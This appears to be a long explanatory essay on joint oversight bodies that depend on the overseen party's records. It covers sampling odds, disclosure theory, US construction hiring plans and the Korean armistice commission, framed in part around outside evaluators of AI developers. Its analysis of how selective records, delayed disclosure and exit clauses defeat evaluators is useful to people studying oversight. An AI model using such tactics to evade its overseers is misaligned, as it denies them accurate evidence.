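# Joint oversight bodies that depend on records kept by the parties they oversee

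## What a joint oversight body can know and do

A joint body is an oversight body that decides its membership, rules or publications together with the parties it oversees. An overseen party, which may be a company, union, laboratory, army or agency, makes the decisions being monitored and also has a say in how the monitoring works. Examples include joint committees on construction hiring in the United States, the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission in Korea, the World Anti-Doping Agency in its dealings with a Moscow laboratory, and the Deployment Safety Board of OpenAI and Microsoft. Newer arrangements in artificial intelligence include reviews of company records by METR (an organisation that tests AI models), the placement of outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and the White House accord with AI companies. Some of these are joint bodies in the strict sense. Others are contracts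 under which a company lets an outsider look at its work, and they raise the same difficulty because the company still helps set the terms and keeps the records.

The two kinds of decision that matter most at an AI developer are those about training runs and those about releases. A training run is the process of training a model, which often takes weeks or months. During the run, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. A release decision is a decision to let people use a model, inside or outside the company. An evaluator is an outside organisation that tests AI models or reviews a developer's safety practices. An embedded evaluator is one whose staff work inside the developer with access to its internal systems.

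### Three powers

Oversight "with teeth" can refer to three different powers, and a body often has some without the others. The first is the power to obtain records, including files, logs, test results and answers from staff. The second is the power to stop a decision before anyone carries it out. The third is the power to penalise after the fact, through fines, disqualification or the loss of a contract.

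The powers to inspect records, stop releases and impose fines are each weak without the others. A body that can only inspect records can document a bad release but can't prevent it. If it can stop releases but sees only what the developer sends, it will tend to stop the ones that the developer has documented candidly. A body that can impose fines but can't inspect records has to wait for somebody to leak evidence of a violation.

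A body has enforcement power if it holds any of the three without needing the overseen party's consent. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) discusses exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw from an evaluation before the evaluator publishes its findings. An evaluator under such a clause may see a great deal by agreement and still have no enforcement power. By contrast, in an example from the same paper, a court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's forensic report on a data breach, a disclosure the consultant could not have forced.

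Some inspectors fall in between, because they have real access but the party they inspect helps set its limits. Charnock and colleagues describe the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who may go only to agreed "strategic points" within the facilities that a state has declared. The state must consent to each inspector by name, and its representatives may accompany them.

A joint body that cannot stop or penalise the parties it oversees has to work by publishing its findings and reporting them to people who can. Charnock and colleagues describe the options for outside evaluations of AI developers. Publication can range from nothing, through a bare statement that a review took place, to a detailed report. The evaluator can report a worrying finding to a senior employee, the board of directors, a government body, or no one. The developer may also be able to redact the report,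 which means removing information before publication. The paper recommends keeping this right narrow and having the evaluator state whether the missing passages matter to its conclusions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the safety policies of 12 AI companies, and all 12 scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

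### Why the parties leave two powers out

The most obvious reason to set up an overseer that cannot stop or punish is that the overseen parties have to consent to it. A party that can refuse oversight altogether will accept the form that constrains it least, and giving someone else a veto constrains it a lot. Charnock and colleagues add that in voluntary schemes, a developer that grants access takes on legal and reputational risk, while a rival that stays out takes on none. Each additional power the body demands makes staying out more attractive.

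Two parties can sign an agreement in weeks, whereas a statute with penalties needs a legislature to pass it and an agency to enforce it, and will probably face lawsuits. The overseen party also worries about delays to its own work, which may have to wait at each point where an outsider can say no.

Protecting trade secrets seems the weakest of the usual reasons for denying a joint oversight body the power to act on what it has read. The concern is that a stop order or a fine normally needs reasons that the party can contest before somebody, and those reasons may contain what the party wants to keep from competitors. Other fields have found ways to let outsiders read secret material. In American patent litigation, Charnock and colleagues report, experts read source code on the owner's secured computers at its lawyers' offices, take no copies away and leave a log of every inspection. Physical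 controls like these limit what can leak, and using them is no reason to deny the body that power.

Finally, a joint body's powers may not come from a statute. Inspectors of American banks, nuclear plants and slaughterhouses work under federal law, and refusing to admit them has legal consequences. A joint body usually relies on a contract, a truce or an exchange of letters. That document can authorize the body to order a halt, but if the overseen party ignores the order, the body can only complain or, at best, sue for breach of contract.

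The typical joint body has, by agreement, some access to records and a right to comment on them, but how useful these powers are depends on the records.

### Sampling from somebody else's files

Information asymmetry means that the overseen party knows facts the body needs and cannot get by itself. Record control, the party's power to decide what its staff write down, keep, show or delete, makes this asymmetry worse and can quickly ruin an inspection.

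A party holds 200 files, and 10 of them show breaches of the rules. The body picks 20 files at random and reads them. Take the ten bad files one at a time. The chance that one of them lies outside the sample is 180/200, since 180 of the 200 files go unread. Given that, the chance that the next one also lies outside is 179/199, and so on down to 171/191 for the tenth. The body therefore finds at least one breach with probability

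1 − (180/200 × 179/199 × … × 171/191) ≈ 1 − 0.34 = 0.66.

That is a decent inspection for a tenth of the reading. Now let the party remove 8 of the 10 bad files before the body arrives. There remain 192 files, 2 of them bad, and the same reasoning gives

1 − (172/192 × 171/191) ≈ 1 − 0.80 = 0.20.

If the party removes all ten, the probability is zero, even if the body reads every remaining file. If the party removes eight, the body would have to read about 80 files instead of 20 to get the probability back to 66%.

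These figures overstate what the body is likely to find, because they are calculated as if it draws the sample itself and its staff recognise every breach they read. If staff recognise only half of the breaches they read, the 66% falls to about 40%, even if the party has removed nothing.

The same numbers determine how large the loss from exposure must be to deter a breach. Suppose the ten files are traces of one breach, worth 1 to the party in some unit, and let L be the party's loss in that unit if the body exposes the breach. The party gains 1 for certain and loses L with probability p, so it holds back only if p × L is greater than 1, which means L must exceed 1/p.

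| What the party does with the ten files | Chance that the body finds at least one | Loss on exposure needed to deter | Body's belief in a breach after a clean sample, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them in place | 66% | about 1.5 | 25% |
| Removes eight | 20% | about 5 | 45% |
| Removes all ten | 0% | no loss suffices | 50% |

The last column shows how much a clean sample should reassure the body. A body that starts at even odds of guilt and knows that nobody has tampered with the files can halve its suspicion, because 0.34/(0.34 + 1) is about 0.25. If a guilty party would have removed eight files, the same sample should barely lower the body's suspicion. But the body sees twenty clean files in both cases and does not know which row of the table applies.

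A joint body has no power to penalise, so it does not control L. It depends on what customers, courts, newspapers or legislators do once it has published, and their response may well fall short of 5 or even of 1.5. Raising L also gives the party more to gain by deleting evidence, if missing records go unpunished. Removing eight files lowers the chance of exposure by about 46 percentage points, which saves the party about 0.46 × L on average. To offset this, the party must also stand to lose something for the removal itself, and somebody must have a real chance of noticing it.

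A joint oversight body can notice missing records more easily when it knows how many were created. If it knows that there were 200 files and finds only 192, it can ask for the other eight. But if the party never wrote those eight files, a count won't show that anything is missing.

### Why silence might give a party away

According to a well-known argument, much of this worry is unnecessary, because a party with decent records will show them unasked and everyone will draw conclusions about parties that don't. Grossman (1981) illustrates the argument with apples in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. A seller offers a closed box that may hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. He knows the number and may keep quiet or be vague, but he may not lie. If he is silent, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, since a seller with even three apples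 would have gained by saying "at least three". If he says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". The seller does best to state the exact number, because the buyer assumes the worst about anything he leaves open. Economists call this unraveling. Sellers with the fullest boxes speak up to stand apart from the rest, then those with the next fullest do, until only sellers with empty boxes have any reason to keep quiet.

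Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result in a more general model, which he called a persuasion game, and he gave a regulated firm facing its regulator as one example. In his proof, a seller can always show all his data, so he will choose a vaguer report only if it leaves the buyer with an estimate of quality at least as high as the full data would. But the estimates of a buyer who understands the seller's motives must be right on average across all the cases that might arise. If they are also never too low, they can never be too high either. The seller therefore gains nothing from a vague report, and the buyer learns everything that bears on his decision.

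If this applied to oversight, a joint body would not need the power to compel records. It could announce that it would presume guilt whenever a party did not produce records, and the parties would then hand them over.

However, the argument assumes that the party cannot lie, that checking and communicating cost almost nothing, and that the audience can absorb what it receives. A cost of disclosure is enough to make parties with worse news withhold it, as *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) notes from earlier work. Milgrom showed that when a buyer can take in only some of the seller's data, the seller reports the most favourable items, and the buyer can infer only that the rest are no better than the worst item shown. An oversight body with four staff is in roughly the buyer's position when a developer has millions of log entries.

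The audience must also be able to act on its suspicion. Grossman's buyer offers less money, but a joint body has no price to lower, so its suspicion hurts the party only if someone else acts on it. The audience must also be suspicious to begin with, and people often are not. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment using a simple version of the game. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not seen, at least without repeated feedback on how their guesses turned out.

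### When nobody knows whether the record exists

The premise that fails most badly for joint bodies is that the audience knows the party has the information. Milgrom's model lets the buyer verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he openly left aside the case in which the number of records is uncertain.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not change the firm's future earnings. One of his answers is that the audience may not know whether a manager has any information to release. As Kolb and Zhou (2026) restate it in *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps*, a party with bad evidence can stay silent and pass for a party with no evidence. The audience therefore cannot treat silence as proof that the party is hiding bad evidence.

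Numbers help here too. Suppose that a safety test gives a score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely, and that the audience puts the chance that the party ran the test at one half. A party that ran it will publish if its score beats what the audience would assume on hearing nothing. That assumption is an average over parties that ran no test, whose expected score is 50, and parties that are sitting on a low one. Write p for the chance that the test took place and t for the cut-off score as a fraction of 100. The party at the cut-off gains nothing either way, so

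t = [(1 − p)/2 + p × t²/2] / [(1 − p) + p × t].

When p is one half, this reduces to t² + 2t − 1 = 0, so t is about 0.41. Scores above 41 are disclosed and scores below 41 are withheld, so the audience never sees the worst 41% of all test results. If the audience is 90% sure that the test took place, the cut-off drops to 24. It drops to zero only when the audience is certain, which is Grossman's result.

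A party can use the same trick with the amount of evidence it shows. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) gives the example of a trading record built up over an incubation period of unknown length. Someone with many poor returns can present a shorter record and pass for a newcomer. A developer that ran a dangerous-capability test twenty times and reports only five runs does much the same, even though all five reports may be accurate.

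AI companies' disclosures fit this picture better than they fit Grossman's. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which graded 13 companies on their transparency, found that only 4 evaluated risks before release and reported the results on release. For the other nine, an outsider cannot easily tell whether a company ran no evaluation or ran one and withheld the result. The index also gives a motive for silence, since reporting risks could bring liability and lawsuits, whereas good capability scores help sell the product. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) predicts similar reluctance to disclose stress tests that point to inadequate safeguards. None of this proves that any particular company is hiding a bad result, and the public evidence could not settle the question.

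The remedy, in principle, is to let the overseer know that a record exists even when it can't see the contents. Serial numbers, automatic logs and rules requiring staff to record every test can all help. Charnock and colleagues expect embedded evaluators to be better at spotting omissions, because they can compare what the developer hands over with what they see in daily practice. A simpler substitute is an attestation, a formal statement by the overseen party that a fact is true, which the evaluator may then publish. An attestation that the evaluator has received every relevant file is meant to supply Milgrom's missing premise. Its reliability depends largely on how serious the consequences would be for the overseen party if the statement proved false.

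Dates on records help, but a party may still delay bad news. In Kolb and Zhou's model, a sender obtains one piece of evidence, at a random moment, about a state of affairs that keeps changing. If the receiver can verify the evidence's date, the sender discloses good news at once, since waiting cannot make it look fresh. The sender discloses bad news only when it is old enough that admitting it no longer lowers the receiver's opinion of the present. Without dates, the sender may save even good news for later, and may withhold bad news for an arbitrarily long time or forever. An oversight body that wants to influence a release decision may therefore get the bad news after the release, even if the records are dated.

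### What to ask of any joint body

The first question is who appoints the body's members and who can remove them, since a member whose seat depends on the overseen party has a reason to accept an innocent explanation for that party's silence. American law bars certain senior bank examiners from taking paid work with a bank they supervised for one year after they leave their agency, even though bank regulators have full enforcement power.

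The next question is who holds the records, and whether anyone outside the overseen party has a second copy or at least a count of them. The answer determines which row of the table the body belongs in. A separate question, which needs a specific answer, is whether the body can act alone to see a file, halt a decision, publish a statement or call a regulator when the overseen party objects. Founding documents often use verbs like "review" and "oversee", which don't specify whether the body has any of these powers.

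The last question is how any concealment came to light. The body's own inspection may have found it, or it may have been exposed by a gap in a numbered series, a duplicate held elsewhere or an insider who talked. If most discoveries came from insiders and duplicates, the inspections were less effective than their reports suggested. This evidence calls for caution because it covers only concealment that failed. If a body has no scandal in its history, the party it oversaw may have been honest, or the body may have read only twenty clean files out of 190 and missed concealment in the rest.

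## Joint committees on construction hiring in the United States

In the 1960s, workers in many American building trades got their jobs through a union. The unions of electricians, plumbers, ironworkers and others trained apprentices, chose their members and often ran the hiring halls that sent workers to contractors. Many of these unions had almost no Black members. According to Losier's *The Rise and Fall of the 1969 Chicago Jobs Campaign*, a 1961 investigation counted 26 Black apprentices among the 2,682 at Chicago's Washburne Trade School, whose graduates could go straight into a union.

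The federal government had leverage over the contractors but not over the unions. Executive Order 11246, which President Johnson issued in 1965, prohibited firms that built with federal money from discriminating and required them to take "affirmative action", meaning active steps to bring excluded groups in. The government could cancel a firm's contract or bar it from future ones. The order did not bind unions, because they were not parties to those contracts. The Legislative Reference Service (1970), a research office for Congress, pointed out that the order also left open what affirmative action required in practice.

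In February 1970 the Department of Labor proposed a way around this gap for 19 cities. Contractors, building unions and minority community groups would agree on hiring goals, in agreements that became known as hometown plans. If they failed to agree, the Department would consider imposing a plan like the one it already had in Philadelphia. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *The Challenge Ahead* (1976) lists 64 voluntary plans and 6 imposed ones in operation in March 1975.

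### How a hometown plan worked

A hometown plan set up a joint body in the strict sense, since representatives of all three groups sat on its committees. The Department's Office of Federal Contract Compliance (OFCC) had to approve the agreement that created it. Each trade usually had a craft committee, which devised programmes to bring in minority workers. An administrative committee above it approved or rejected those programmes and could hear grievances. The unions and contractors kept the membership rolls, apprenticeship registers, referral lists and payrolls.

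The goals varied considerably by city. Rochester, New York, promised 100 minority workers employed or in training in the first year, rising to 150 a year, across all trades combined. Tulsa set a minority percentage of union membership for each of 11 trades. Tulsa's goals are easier to check, because one trade's admissions cannot make up for another's failure to admit anyone, and a trade cannot meet a membership goal with workers who leave after a month.

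The minority members of the committees often started from a weaker position. Contractors and unions had dealt with each other for years, while the community representatives had often first worked together when they negotiated the plan. Some of the other members took little interest. In Miami a union official told staff of the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights that he did not sit on the plan's administrative committee, but the next day a plan official produced a membership list that included the union official.

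While a trade was in good standing, a contractor that had signed the plan needed no hiring goals of its own, provided that the unions it used had adopted some. If OFCC found that a trade had fallen short, contractors on federal projects had to commit to specific goals for that trade and make a "good faith effort" to meet them. Neither the union nor contractors without federal work faced a direct penalty. Several people in Alameda County, California, told the Commission's staff that the terms for trades in good standing were the more onerous, in which case a union might prefer to fail. OFCC wrote in the autumn of 1973 that 335 trades had missed their goals. In July 1974 it announced that it was moving a number of trades in 21 localities to the stricter terms for federal contractors.

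### The Chicago Plan

Chicago's plan came out of protests in 1969. That summer the Coalition for United Community Action, an alliance of civil rights and neighbourhood groups, joined with members of the city's three largest Black street gangs to stop work at some twenty building sites. They demanded 10,000 places for on-the-job trainees. The contractors won an injunction against the protests, the police arrested several gang leaders, and a crowd of about 3,500 white construction workers disrupted a federal hearing on discrimination in the trades. Mayor Richard J. Daley then brokered a settlement between the coalition, the contractors and the unions. Eleven coalition representatives signed it on 12 January 1970.

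Some accounts put the target at 4,000 workers and trainees, but the components Losier gives add up to 3,000: a thousand Black workers to start jobs at once, a thousand young men to train on the job and a thousand to enter Washburne. The Department of Labor contributed $449,112. An Administrative Committee and an Operations Committee, with all the parties represented, were to carry out the agreement one trade at a time. Each union pledged in good faith to write its own plan for taking in trainees and to recruit them through five new centres. The agreement did not guarantee federal enforcement or provide for affirmative action data, so the committees had to depend largely on what each union chose to tell them. C. T. Vivian, one of the coalition's leaders, had worried during the talks that without a strong agreement they would be "fighting the battle with 19 different locals", meaning each local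 union branch separately.

By August 1970, seven months after the signing, the unions had given training places to 75 young Black people, 2.5% of the target, and promised 75 more without setting a date. An investigation sponsored by the coalition found the plan unworkable, and the coalition began working on a replacement, which followed in 1972. The historian Erik Gellman, whom Losier quotes, blames the unions' lack of effort and the administrative committee's limited power to sanction them. The coalition could see the failure without the unions' files because its own members were waiting for work.

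The 1972 plan did better but still placed hundreds of workers rather than thousands. It is unclear how many of those placements an audit would have confirmed. The auditors OFCC sent out in 1973 completed only part of the Chicago audit, and there is no full federal count to compare with the parties' claims.

By 1974 "Chicago Plan" also referred to a condition of federal funding. Judge Fairchild, of the federal appeals court in Chicago, heard a case about a bidder on a federally assisted contract who had failed to submit the hiring commitment the plan required. In another case before the same court, Judge Cummings credited the Chicago Plan with giving Frank Daniels, a Black pipefitter and welder, his start in the trade.

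### What the auditors counted

The 1973 audit was OFCC's first comprehensive look at the hometown plans. Auditors attempted to review 44 plans and obtained usable results for 40. Each administrative committee first supplied the names, trades and employers of the minority workers placed in the plan's first year. Auditors then interviewed those workers to confirm their race or ethnicity, placement and how long they had worked. The 40 plans had promised 6,573 placements, and the auditors credited 3,243, a little under half. Four plans met their totals, but in two of those at least half of the trades missed their goals.

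Interviewing the workers was a sound way to catch invented names, but the definition of a placement was flawed. A person counted after 30 days' work, even if he had since been laid off. Auditors could also credit people placed up to 90 days before a plan's approval, so 15 months of hiring could count towards a 12-month goal. They did not subtract anyone who had left or record whether a worker was new to construction or had come from a non-union firm.

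Suppose a union has 40 minority members, admits 15 during the year and loses 20. The audit credits the plan with 15 placements, although minority membership has fallen to 35. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights could not tell whether flaws of this kind inflated the national figure by 10% or by 80%. The Department of Labor replied that even workers who had only moved from non-union jobs would earn higher wages. The Commission accepted this, but it had asked whether minority employment and union membership had grown, and higher wages for people already in the industry would not show that.

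Miami shows how an accurate count can support a misleading result. The audit there should have covered fifteen union bodies in the skilled trades but covered only ten, missing the electricians, ironworkers, boilermakers, marble polishers and bricklayers. Auditors also included two locals of unskilled workers whose membership had been 100% and 89% minority before the plan began, and reported that both had met their goals. In its letter, OFCC counted most Miami trades as successes. Fewer than half would have qualified if it had left out those two locals and listed the five missing trades as unaudited. The head counts for the trades that auditors did visit were probably about right, however, and in several cases they were lower than the numbers the Commission's own staff obtained from interviews with union officials and others.

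Claims about apprentices proved less reliable when somebody checked them against an outside register. Project Build, a recruitment programme in Washington, D.C., claimed to have put 659 trainees into apprenticeships or similar programmes by November 1972. Officials of the city's Manpower Administration searched the registers and could confirm 382, though a few of the missing names may have been on registers outside the city. Of the 382, 13 had finished, 174 were still training, and the other 195 had dropped out or had their apprenticeships cancelled.

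Federally funded apprenticeship recruiters also used the word "placement" loosely. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress, found that more than half of the placements they reported in 1976 were in jobs that were not apprenticeships. A later GAO report, *Federal Efforts To Increase Minority Opportunities in Skilled Construction Craft Unions* (1979), concluded that minorities had made little progress among the fully trained members of these unions between 1972 and 1976. The membership figures that unions sent to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission were inaccurate and incomplete, and nobody had verified them.

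### Why hiring is hard to monitor

A refusal to hire leaves little written record. A dispatcher at a hiring hall who passes over a name need not write anything down, and a worker who hears that the union isn't taking people may never fill in a form. Hundreds of dispatchers, union officers and personnel managers made such decisions in hundreds of offices and on hundreds of building sites, many of them informally, so inspectors often had no file to examine.

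When contractors do write down their reasons for hiring decisions, they tend to do so late. A contractor that missed its goals under an imposed plan received a "show-cause notice", which required it to demonstrate a good-faith effort. By then it knew what it had to explain. It could produce letters to recruitment agencies and certificates from training schemes, but these did not show why a foreman chose one plumber over another. The evidence in disputes over why AI companies dismissed certain researchers has the same weakness.

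The hiring party also decides who counts as an applicant, which can make an unfair process look fair in the records. Suppose 200 people want work in a trade, including 60 from minority groups, and the union's referral list has 100 names, including 10 from minority groups. The union refers 50 people, including 5 from minority groups.

| Compared with | Minority workers sent out | Other workers sent out |
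|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the union's list | 5 of 10 (50%) | 45 of 90 (50%) |
| Everyone who wanted work | 5 of 60 (8%) | 45 of 140 (32%) |

An auditor with full access to the referral list would see equal treatment, because the exclusion took place earlier, when the union decided whom to put on the list. To find it, the auditor would need to know about people who appear nowhere in the union's records. This gives the union unusually strong control over the record, since the exclusion stays hidden without anyone deleting anything.

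OFCC could not keep up even with the records it received. In August 1974 it had about 30 professional staff for construction, most of whom also had other duties. Three of them, in the New York office, monitored ten plans. Contractors in the imposed-plan areas sent in monthly reports of hours worked. A computer totalled the hours until May 1973, when the money ran out, and afterwards staff filed the reports in folders.

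### Goals tied to federal contracts

The Philadelphia Plan used the government's power as a customer. A firm bidding on a large federal or federally assisted project had to commit to minority employment goals for each trade. Federal officials first put the plan into effect in November 1967. After a ruling that it was illegal, the Nixon administration introduced a revised version, which the courts upheld. By the early 1970s Washington, Atlanta, San Francisco, St. Louis and Camden, New Jersey, had imposed plans as well. The government, not a joint committee, set the terms of these plans and could stop a firm's contracts.

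The government rarely used its power to bar contractors. By July 1975 it had barred six construction contractors or settled with them in court after starting the process. None was particularly large, and the government had lifted all but one of the bans by August 1974. To bar a contractor, it had to give notice, attempt conciliation, hold a formal hearing and get the approval of two cabinet members.

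A deeper problem was that the inspections covered only a small share of the workers. A federal team would spend about a week visiting building sites in a city and counting the minority workers present on the day of each visit. In Philadelphia in September 1973, the team found that 16 of 127 plumbers and pipefitters, or 13%, were minority workers, against a goal of 20 to 24%. But more than 2,000 people in those trades were available for work on the plan's projects. Across five cities, the teams saw fewer than a tenth as many workers as the unions had members, and they saw them only on federally funded projects.

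A union could therefore satisfy inspectors by sending its existing minority members to the federal sites. In Washington the unions in the trades covered by the plan had 7,764 members in 1971, of whom 513, or 6.6%, belonged to minorities. In August 1973 inspectors counted 2,186 workers on federal sites and found that 460, or 21%, were minority workers. If the unions had sent all 513 to those sites, the minority share there would have been

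513 / 2,186 ≈ 23%,

without a single new member. The real unions could not have managed quite this, because some trades had too few minority members to supply the workers seen on site, and the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights reckoned that between 203 and 229 of the 460 must have been newcomers. Many of those could have been apprentices, or workers on temporary permits, who never became members.

The Commission applied the same test to 48 trades in the five cities. In 32 of them, minority members who had joined before the plan began could have supplied every minority worker that inspectors saw. In 13 others, inspectors saw more minority workers than those members could have supplied, by 263 people in all. The remaining three trades lacked data. The official counts therefore couldn't be used to distinguish new hiring from the movement of existing members between sites. A union that could steer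 its minority members into the inspectors' sample would not have needed to remove any files. One Washington contractor admitted moving minority employees to a federal site to satisfy a show-cause notice, but the Commission's results do not prove that unions moved members in this way.

Golland (2014), in *The Philadelphia Plan (1967-1970)*, is more favorable, crediting the plan with integrating the skilled construction unions in Philadelphia and several other cities. He adds that the unions were losing control of hiring during the 1970s, which limited the value of integrating them. His account is compatible with the audits if "integrating" means ending all-white membership. The inspection figures are too weak to support a claim that the unions gained large numbers of nonwhite members.

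### Committees under a court

The steel industry adopted an arrangement that resembled a hometown plan but was enforceable in court. In April 1974, nine steel companies and the United Steelworkers settled federal discrimination claims through two consent decrees, which are agreements that a court approves and can enforce. The settlement provided about $31 million in back pay. Committees of company and union members carried out the terms at each plant. An industry-wide Audit and Review Committee, on which the government also had a seat, took up matters that the plants could not settle. If that failed, the matter could go to the court, which could order a company to meet its obligations.

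The back pay shows that the settlement cost the companies money, but it is little evidence of how well the committees detected discrimination. The committees' job was also easier in steel than in construction. A mill has a permanent workforce, and much of the settlement concerned transfers and promotions among people already on the payroll. The seniority roster showed who could compete for a vacancy, so a committee could work out whom the company had passed over. Construction committees had no such list. If the steel committees did better than the hometown plans, the roster may have been as much of the reason as the judge.

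After protests by Black workers, the Justice Department sued four building unions in Seattle, and in 1970 a federal judge found that their hiring halls and apprenticeship programmes broke the law. Griffey describes how resistance on the job undermined the court's remedy for two years. By June 1972 Tyree Scott, who had led the protests, was telling workers that they wanted not only jobs but some control over them. The court could open the hiring halls to Black workers, but it had no daily presence on the sites where foremen and crews decided how to treat them.

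### The case for voluntary plans

Supporters of the hometown plans could point out that consent was the only way to bring the unions in. Under the executive order a union could ignore the government, and some did. In *United States v. United Brotherhood of Carpenters and Joiners of America*, Sprecher considered whether a union broke civil rights law merely by refusing to cooperate with a plan it had never joined. A union that signed a hometown plan at least accepted a goal. The model agreement also covered all of a signatory's construction work, including private jobs, whereas an imposed plan didn't apply to a contractor with no large federal project.

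In Indianapolis, members of the minority coalition sat on every craft committee, and unions, contractors and government officials came to rely on their local expertise. The evidence for this success concerns how the coalition negotiated the plan and does not show that more people got work. In Boston, the industry made a weaker promise in June 1970, to "make every effort" to bring at least 2,000 more non-white workers into the unions over five years. According to When and Where in Boston's *Boston Plan is signed*, nobody ever fully carried out the plan.

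The comparison supports what backers of the hometown plans claimed about coverage, but not what they claimed about results. Even with a generous definition of a placement, the hometown plans reached less than half of their goals. This does not show that the imposed plans did better, because the two sets of inspectors counted different things and neither count measured the growth of minority employment. Adding a power to punish did not help much when officials rarely used it and could not identify the workers counted in the figures. Contractors' monthly reports omitted names, Social Security numbers and union status, so an inspector on a site could not check the reports against the workers there.

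In June 1975 the Department of Labor proposed new plans for New York and Philadelphia. The plans would have covered almost every building trade, lowered the threshold for federal contracts from $500,000 to $10,000, and based the goals on the minority share of the local labour force. They still placed no duties on unions and left the reporting system unchanged, and eight months later they were not yet in force.

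## The Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission in Korea

The armistice of 27 July 1953 ended three years of fighting between the United Nations Command, an American-led force allied with South Korea, and the armies of North Korea and China. It also created the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission, a joint body in the strict sense, to check that neither side used the truce to build up its forces. Neither the commission nor the body it reported to could impose a penalty comparable to barring a contractor for missing its hiring goals, which American officials could do but seldom did.

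The commission had four members. The UN Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland, and the northern side nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. Under the USC US-China Institute's *Armistice Agreement for the Restoration of the South Korean State* (1953), "neutral" meant only that a country's combat forces had not fought in Korea. The commission could act when equal numbers from each pair were present. It reported to the Military Armistice Commission, which had five officers from each side and no chairman. Those officers were to settle violations by negotiation. The commanders who had signed the armistice remained responsible for enforcing it.

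The UN Command had asked for a stronger arrangement in which each side could inspect the other without restriction, according to *Die Schweiz und die NNSC*, a volume of Swiss diplomatic documents (Zala, Steiner and Bär, 2023). In December 1951 the northern side instead proposed neutral inspectors who would work only at agreed ports of entry, and the UN Command accepted.

### What the commission monitored

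Neither side could bring in reinforcements, but each could rotate its soldiers man for man, as long as no more than 35,000 arrived in a month and its total arrivals since the armistice never exceeded its total departures. Each side could also replace aircraft, armoured vehicles, weapons and ammunition that it had lost, worn out or used up, piece for piece, with items of the same type and effectiveness. All this traffic had to pass through ten named ports of entry, five in the North and five in the South.

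Each of the two commands reported daily figures for arrivals and departures at every port. It also reported every incoming shipment of weapons and stated what had happened to the weapons being replaced. Ten inspection teams were stationed at the ports to check the figures. Ten mobile teams waited near the commission's headquarters to investigate suspected violations elsewhere, and the senior officer of either side could request an investigation without the other's agreement. Each pair of countries supplied half the officers on every team.

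The rule on soldiers limited the difference between arrivals and departures, both of which were large, so small errors could add up. Suppose a command brings in 35,000 soldiers in a month and reports 35,000 departures, but 5% of those departures are invented. It gains 1,750 soldiers that month, or 21,000 over a year if it keeps doing this, and its reports still balance. Inspectors could catch this if they counted departures as carefully as arrivals, but they would miss soldiers who crossed the border by a road they weren't watching.

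### What the teams saw

In the North, inspectors had to give two hours' notice, checked the transports that the North Korean authorities had told them about, and could not see original documents. *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson, 2006) draws on Swiss and Swedish accounts of the inspections. At Manpo, the team checked about four trains a week, and the contents always matched the reported figures exactly. At Sinanju, there was no traffic. Sven Grafström, who led the Swedish delegation, went to Sinuiju in November 1953 with an inspection party of about thirty and saw many boxes of apples at one railway station and scrap at another.

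The perfect match at Manpo was very weak evidence, because the same authorities announced the trains and supplied the figures. James M. Lee, a former adviser to the UN Command, wrote that there was strong evidence of illegal weapons and aircraft entering the North outside the designated ports. Lee was not a neutral witness, but the commission had no way to contradict him. Grafström thought effective control would require at least about a hundred inspection sites, rather than five on each side.

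The northern side privately gave a reason for keeping its documents closed. Smetánka, in *Korean Security and the 65 Year Search for Peace*, describes Czech foreign ministry records of some fifty secret meetings at which Polish and Czechoslovak delegates consulted Chinese and North Korean officers. About a hundred such meetings took place in the commission's first year. In February 1954 the Chinese and North Koreans explained that the North was importing industrial plants connected with its defence, and that the enemy could learn from import documents how fast it was rebuilding. The South, they said, imported consumer goods and could safely show its papers. The worry may have been sincere, but without the documents inspectors could not check whether a crate was listed as machine tools or aircraft parts.

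Even the North's own nominees did not get reliable information. According to Charles University's *Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission and Repatriation Commission*, internal Czechoslovak reports complained that North Korea gave false information and too little help. Tomek, writing in the same volume as Smetánka, adds that the North Korean army concealed illegal minefields in the demilitarized zone and that one of the mines seriously wounded a Polish delegate in 1958.

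The South was more open at first. According to a Swedish military history that Jonsson quotes, the southern side reported quickly and "probably fairly", but Grafström found the UN Command so careless with its weapons reports that his teams struggled to evaluate the statistics. From April 1954, the UN Command no longer showed inspectors original documents and required them to apply before checking a troop rotation.

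Fritz Real led the Swiss delegation in 1956, the year inspection ended. His final report, *Schlussbericht des Chefs der schweizerischen NNSC-Delegation, Minister Real* (published in 2023), describes inspection in the southern ports as practically frozen. The UN Command cited the need to avoid incidents with hostile South Koreans. It had handed much of the port work to South Korean services, and it offered helicopter flights over the ports in place of checks on the ground. Real could hardly reconcile this with the armistice. He noticed that the Poles and Czechoslovaks barely complained, and supposed that they wanted to preserve the commission no matter what. When inspection ended, the American magazine Time gave a different account, calling it a one-sided farce in which the teams "freely ranged" the South.

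### Two against two

The commission first split over a case in the South. In August 1953 the northern side asked for an investigation of prisoner-of-war camps there, alleging that the UN Command was obstructing North Korean Red Cross delegates. Officers from all four countries were to investigate, but the members could not agree on the outcome and sent no joint report.

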